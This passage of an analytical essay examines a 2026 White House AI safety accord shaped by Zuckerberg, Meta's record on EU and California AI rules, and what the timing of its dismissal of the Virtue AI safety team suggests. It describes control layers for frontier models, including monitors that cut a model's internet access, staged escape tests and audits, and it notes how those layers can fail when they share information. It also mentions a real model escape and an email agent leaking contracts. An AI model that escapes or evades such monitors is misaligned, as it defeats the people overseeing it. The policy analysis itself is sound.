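The White House Accord was largely Zuckerberg's idea. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) first reported that it grew out of his conversation with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for Xi Jinping the week before the signing. Zuckerberg then circulated a draft, and Huang gathered support for it. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Politico's sources described Zuckerberg as the chief architect. Microsoft and Amazon sent senior figures to the White House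 lunch but did not sign.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that the signatories agreed to set up over their most capable models. In a case like the August hack, the first layer would be the controls themselves, such as a monitor that detects when a model under test reaches the public internet and cuts the connection. Second, an internal team would check that the monitor works, perhaps by staging an escape, and make sure that someone repairs any fault. Third, an outside auditor would assess whether the controls are working. Fourth, an independent committee of the board would hear from the people running the controls, the internal team and the auditor, and make sure that the company fixes what they found.

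If Meta's monitor had failed in a staged escape in July, the internal team could have reported the failure before the real escape. The four layers are less useful if they all rely on the same information. An auditor who sees only the test logs that Meta selects may approve a monitor that fails elsewhere, and the board committee would then hear the same mistaken assurance from two sources.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. The accord carries no penalties and creates no new legal requirements, though its text allows for later laws. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls it a formal version of industry self-regulation. Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as companies "accepting responsibility", while Amodei, who also signed, stressed that it was only a start.

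Zuckerberg used the same words, telling reporters that the accord was "a start" that the whole industry could accept. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that he also spoke of the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended. That is a reasonable defence of modest terms, since companies can adopt a voluntary scheme within weeks, whereas a law may take years, and a short agreement with six signatures may achieve more than a strict one that nobody signs. Critics can reply that Meta helped choose the terms by which others would judge it, only weeks after Zuckerberg had raised concerns about a regulator.

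When Meta signed, the accord had no timetable. The government's AI task force then adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*) and met the companies on 3 December. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

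The order of these dates is slightly odd, because a company may hire its auditor a month before it has the standards the auditor will judge it by. The standards are also internal, so the value of an audit depends on how demanding they are. An auditor can confirm in an afternoon that a monitor exists, if that is all Meta's standard requires. If the monitor must stop 99 of 100 staged escapes, the auditor has to run or inspect the tests, and the result shows how well the monitor works.

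The wording on boards is even softer. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a White House statement, via Reuters, that each company "will aim" to have an independent committee review its compliance by the end of January. At Meta, such a committee would also have particular difficulty staying independent, because Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes and can replace directors who displease him.

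Meta can meet parts of the accord with the staff, tests and framework it already had. The outside auditor would be the larger change. Although the accord is voluntary, companies may be nervous about breaking it because the government has already used export controls to pull a competitor's models.

### Meta and binding rules

Meta had been much less willing to accept a voluntary code in Europe. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI, the broad models that underlie chatbots and agents. Companies could sign it to show how they would comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said Meta would not sign because the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. He also argued that it would slow the development of advanced models in Europe and hurt companies that build on them.

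More than 40 large European firms, including Airbus and Mercedes-Benz, shared Meta's wider complaint and had asked Brussels to delay parts of the Act. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, so a leading lab could evidently meet its terms. Meta was still bound by the law after refusing to sign, and would have to demonstrate compliance in some other way, probably with more questions from regulators.

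The code's safety chapter already provided for independent outside evaluators in many cases, and Meta accepted an outside auditor in the White House Accord fourteen months later. Meta's view of outside checks may have changed, particularly after the August hack. Another possible explanation is that a European regulator could use the code to judge whether Meta was obeying a law with heavy fines, while Meta itself will largely decide whether it has kept the accord.

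In the United States, Meta has spent money to influence who writes the rules on AI. In 2025 it set up two super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. One focuses on California and the other on state races elsewhere. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta was preparing to spend $65 million through such groups that year. Meta says it is doing this because inconsistent state laws would hold back American AI. The concern has some merit, since a company that releases one model nationwide may have to satisfy many different reporting rules. Critics see the spending as an attempt to prevent state laws while there is no strong federal law to replace them.

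California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Meta easily exceeds the revenue threshold, and its largest models probably exceed the computing threshold. A company that meets both must publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a report on each new frontier model by the day of its release. It must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

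These duties partly explain why Meta publishes so much about its models, so the documents are weaker evidence of voluntary caution than they would have been in 2024. The duties also matter for Muse Wonder, whose full report Meta postponed. The model card released at launch may have met the legal requirements, but if it left out anything required, the full report came too late. The August hack is harder to classify because the legal definition of a critical incident mostly concerns death, injury and catastrophic risk.

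The penalty is at most $1 million for each violation, which is less than three minutes of Meta's 2025 revenue of about $200 billion. Bad publicity or a lawsuit by the state's attorney general would probably worry the company more.

The law does not set a minimum number of safety staff, so Meta could dismiss the Virtue AI team without breaking it. It does protect employees who assess the risk of critical incidents. A company may not punish them for reporting a serious danger of catastrophe or a breach of the law, or use a contract to stop them from telling the authorities. If Meta had dismissed a member of the team for warning the attorney general that a Muse model could help to make a biological weapon, the dismissal would have been illegal. A complaint that an email agent leaks contracts, which is closer to the work Meta had hired the team to do, would probably not be protected. No report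 suggests that anyone made either complaint.

### How much the timing reveals

Zuckerberg had the conversation that led to the accord in the week of 21 September, so Meta could have considered the accord when deciding on the dismissal only in the last 11 or so of the 99 days between the news of the hire and the news of the dismissal. If the decision were equally likely to fall on any of those 99 days, the chance that Meta made it with the accord in mind would be about 11 percent. The true chance is probably higher, because problems take time to build up and news of a dismissal often leaks within days. But Meta could still have made the decision before anyone had thought of the accord.

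Meta certainly knew about the broader regulatory pressure. White House officials had briefed it on the proposed regulator in mid-August, and it had disclosed the hack earlier that month. If Meta decided on the dismissal in early September, it therefore still chose to lose security specialists while under federal scrutiny.

Most dates that month would have looked significant, though. Politico reported the phone call about the regulator on 3 September, the coalition sent its letter on the 9th, the slowdown debate made headlines on the 16th, and the companies signed the accord on the 29th. Of the 30 days in September, 23 fell on one of those dates or within a week after one, so a dismissal on a random day had about a 77 percent chance of seeming to follow closely on a political event.

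Meta also did not fully control when the dismissal became public, because Semafor decided when to publish. Its reporter was covering the accord that same week and may have received the tip about the team in conversations about the accord, which would explain why the two stories appeared together. Stone could have declined to comment, but by then that might have looked worse.

If Meta did make the decision in the last days of September, however, knowing what it was about to sign, critics could argue that it was indifferent to regulators because the agreement carried no penalties and the White House was friendly, and that it saw no harm in losing the team. The accord calls for people who can check whether safety controls work, and the Virtue AI founders had spent years developing such tests. Letting them go just before Meta needed more of this expertise would suggest that it regarded the commitment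 as a formality.

The same date could equally mean that the working relationship had become very bad. Zuckerberg had just put his reputation behind the accord, and an embarrassing story about safety staff could only hurt it. Meta went ahead anyway, perhaps because its managers thought they could not wait even a few weeks. A serious conflict would explain the haste, but it would not show who was right.

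Poor coordination explains the hasty dismissal better than indifference to safety does. On that explanation, the managers who ended the arrangement were not thinking about Washington, and the people working on the accord did not know about the team. A company that cared only about appearances would have kept the team on the payroll until November, when fewer reporters were writing about the accord. A company that cared about safety would also have preferred to avoid the story. The awkward date is therefore surprising on either view and does little to show which is right.

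The timing would be strong evidence if Meta's internal plan for the accord had assigned the Virtue AI team to test the controls, and Meta dismissed the team without naming a replacement. That would show that Meta had given up a specific safety task after promising to do it. If the plan had assigned the testing to Summer Yue's alignment staff from the beginning, the loss of the Virtue AI team would hardly affect the accord.

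Reuters' account of the December meeting does not mention the Virtue AI team, and Senator Blunt Rochester's letter to Zuckerberg about the August hack was written too early to mention it. Meta's new internal team gives officials and legislators a natural occasion to raise the dismissal. They could ask Meta who will be on the new team, whether its members can delay a release, and who has been testing Meta's agents against malicious emails since October.
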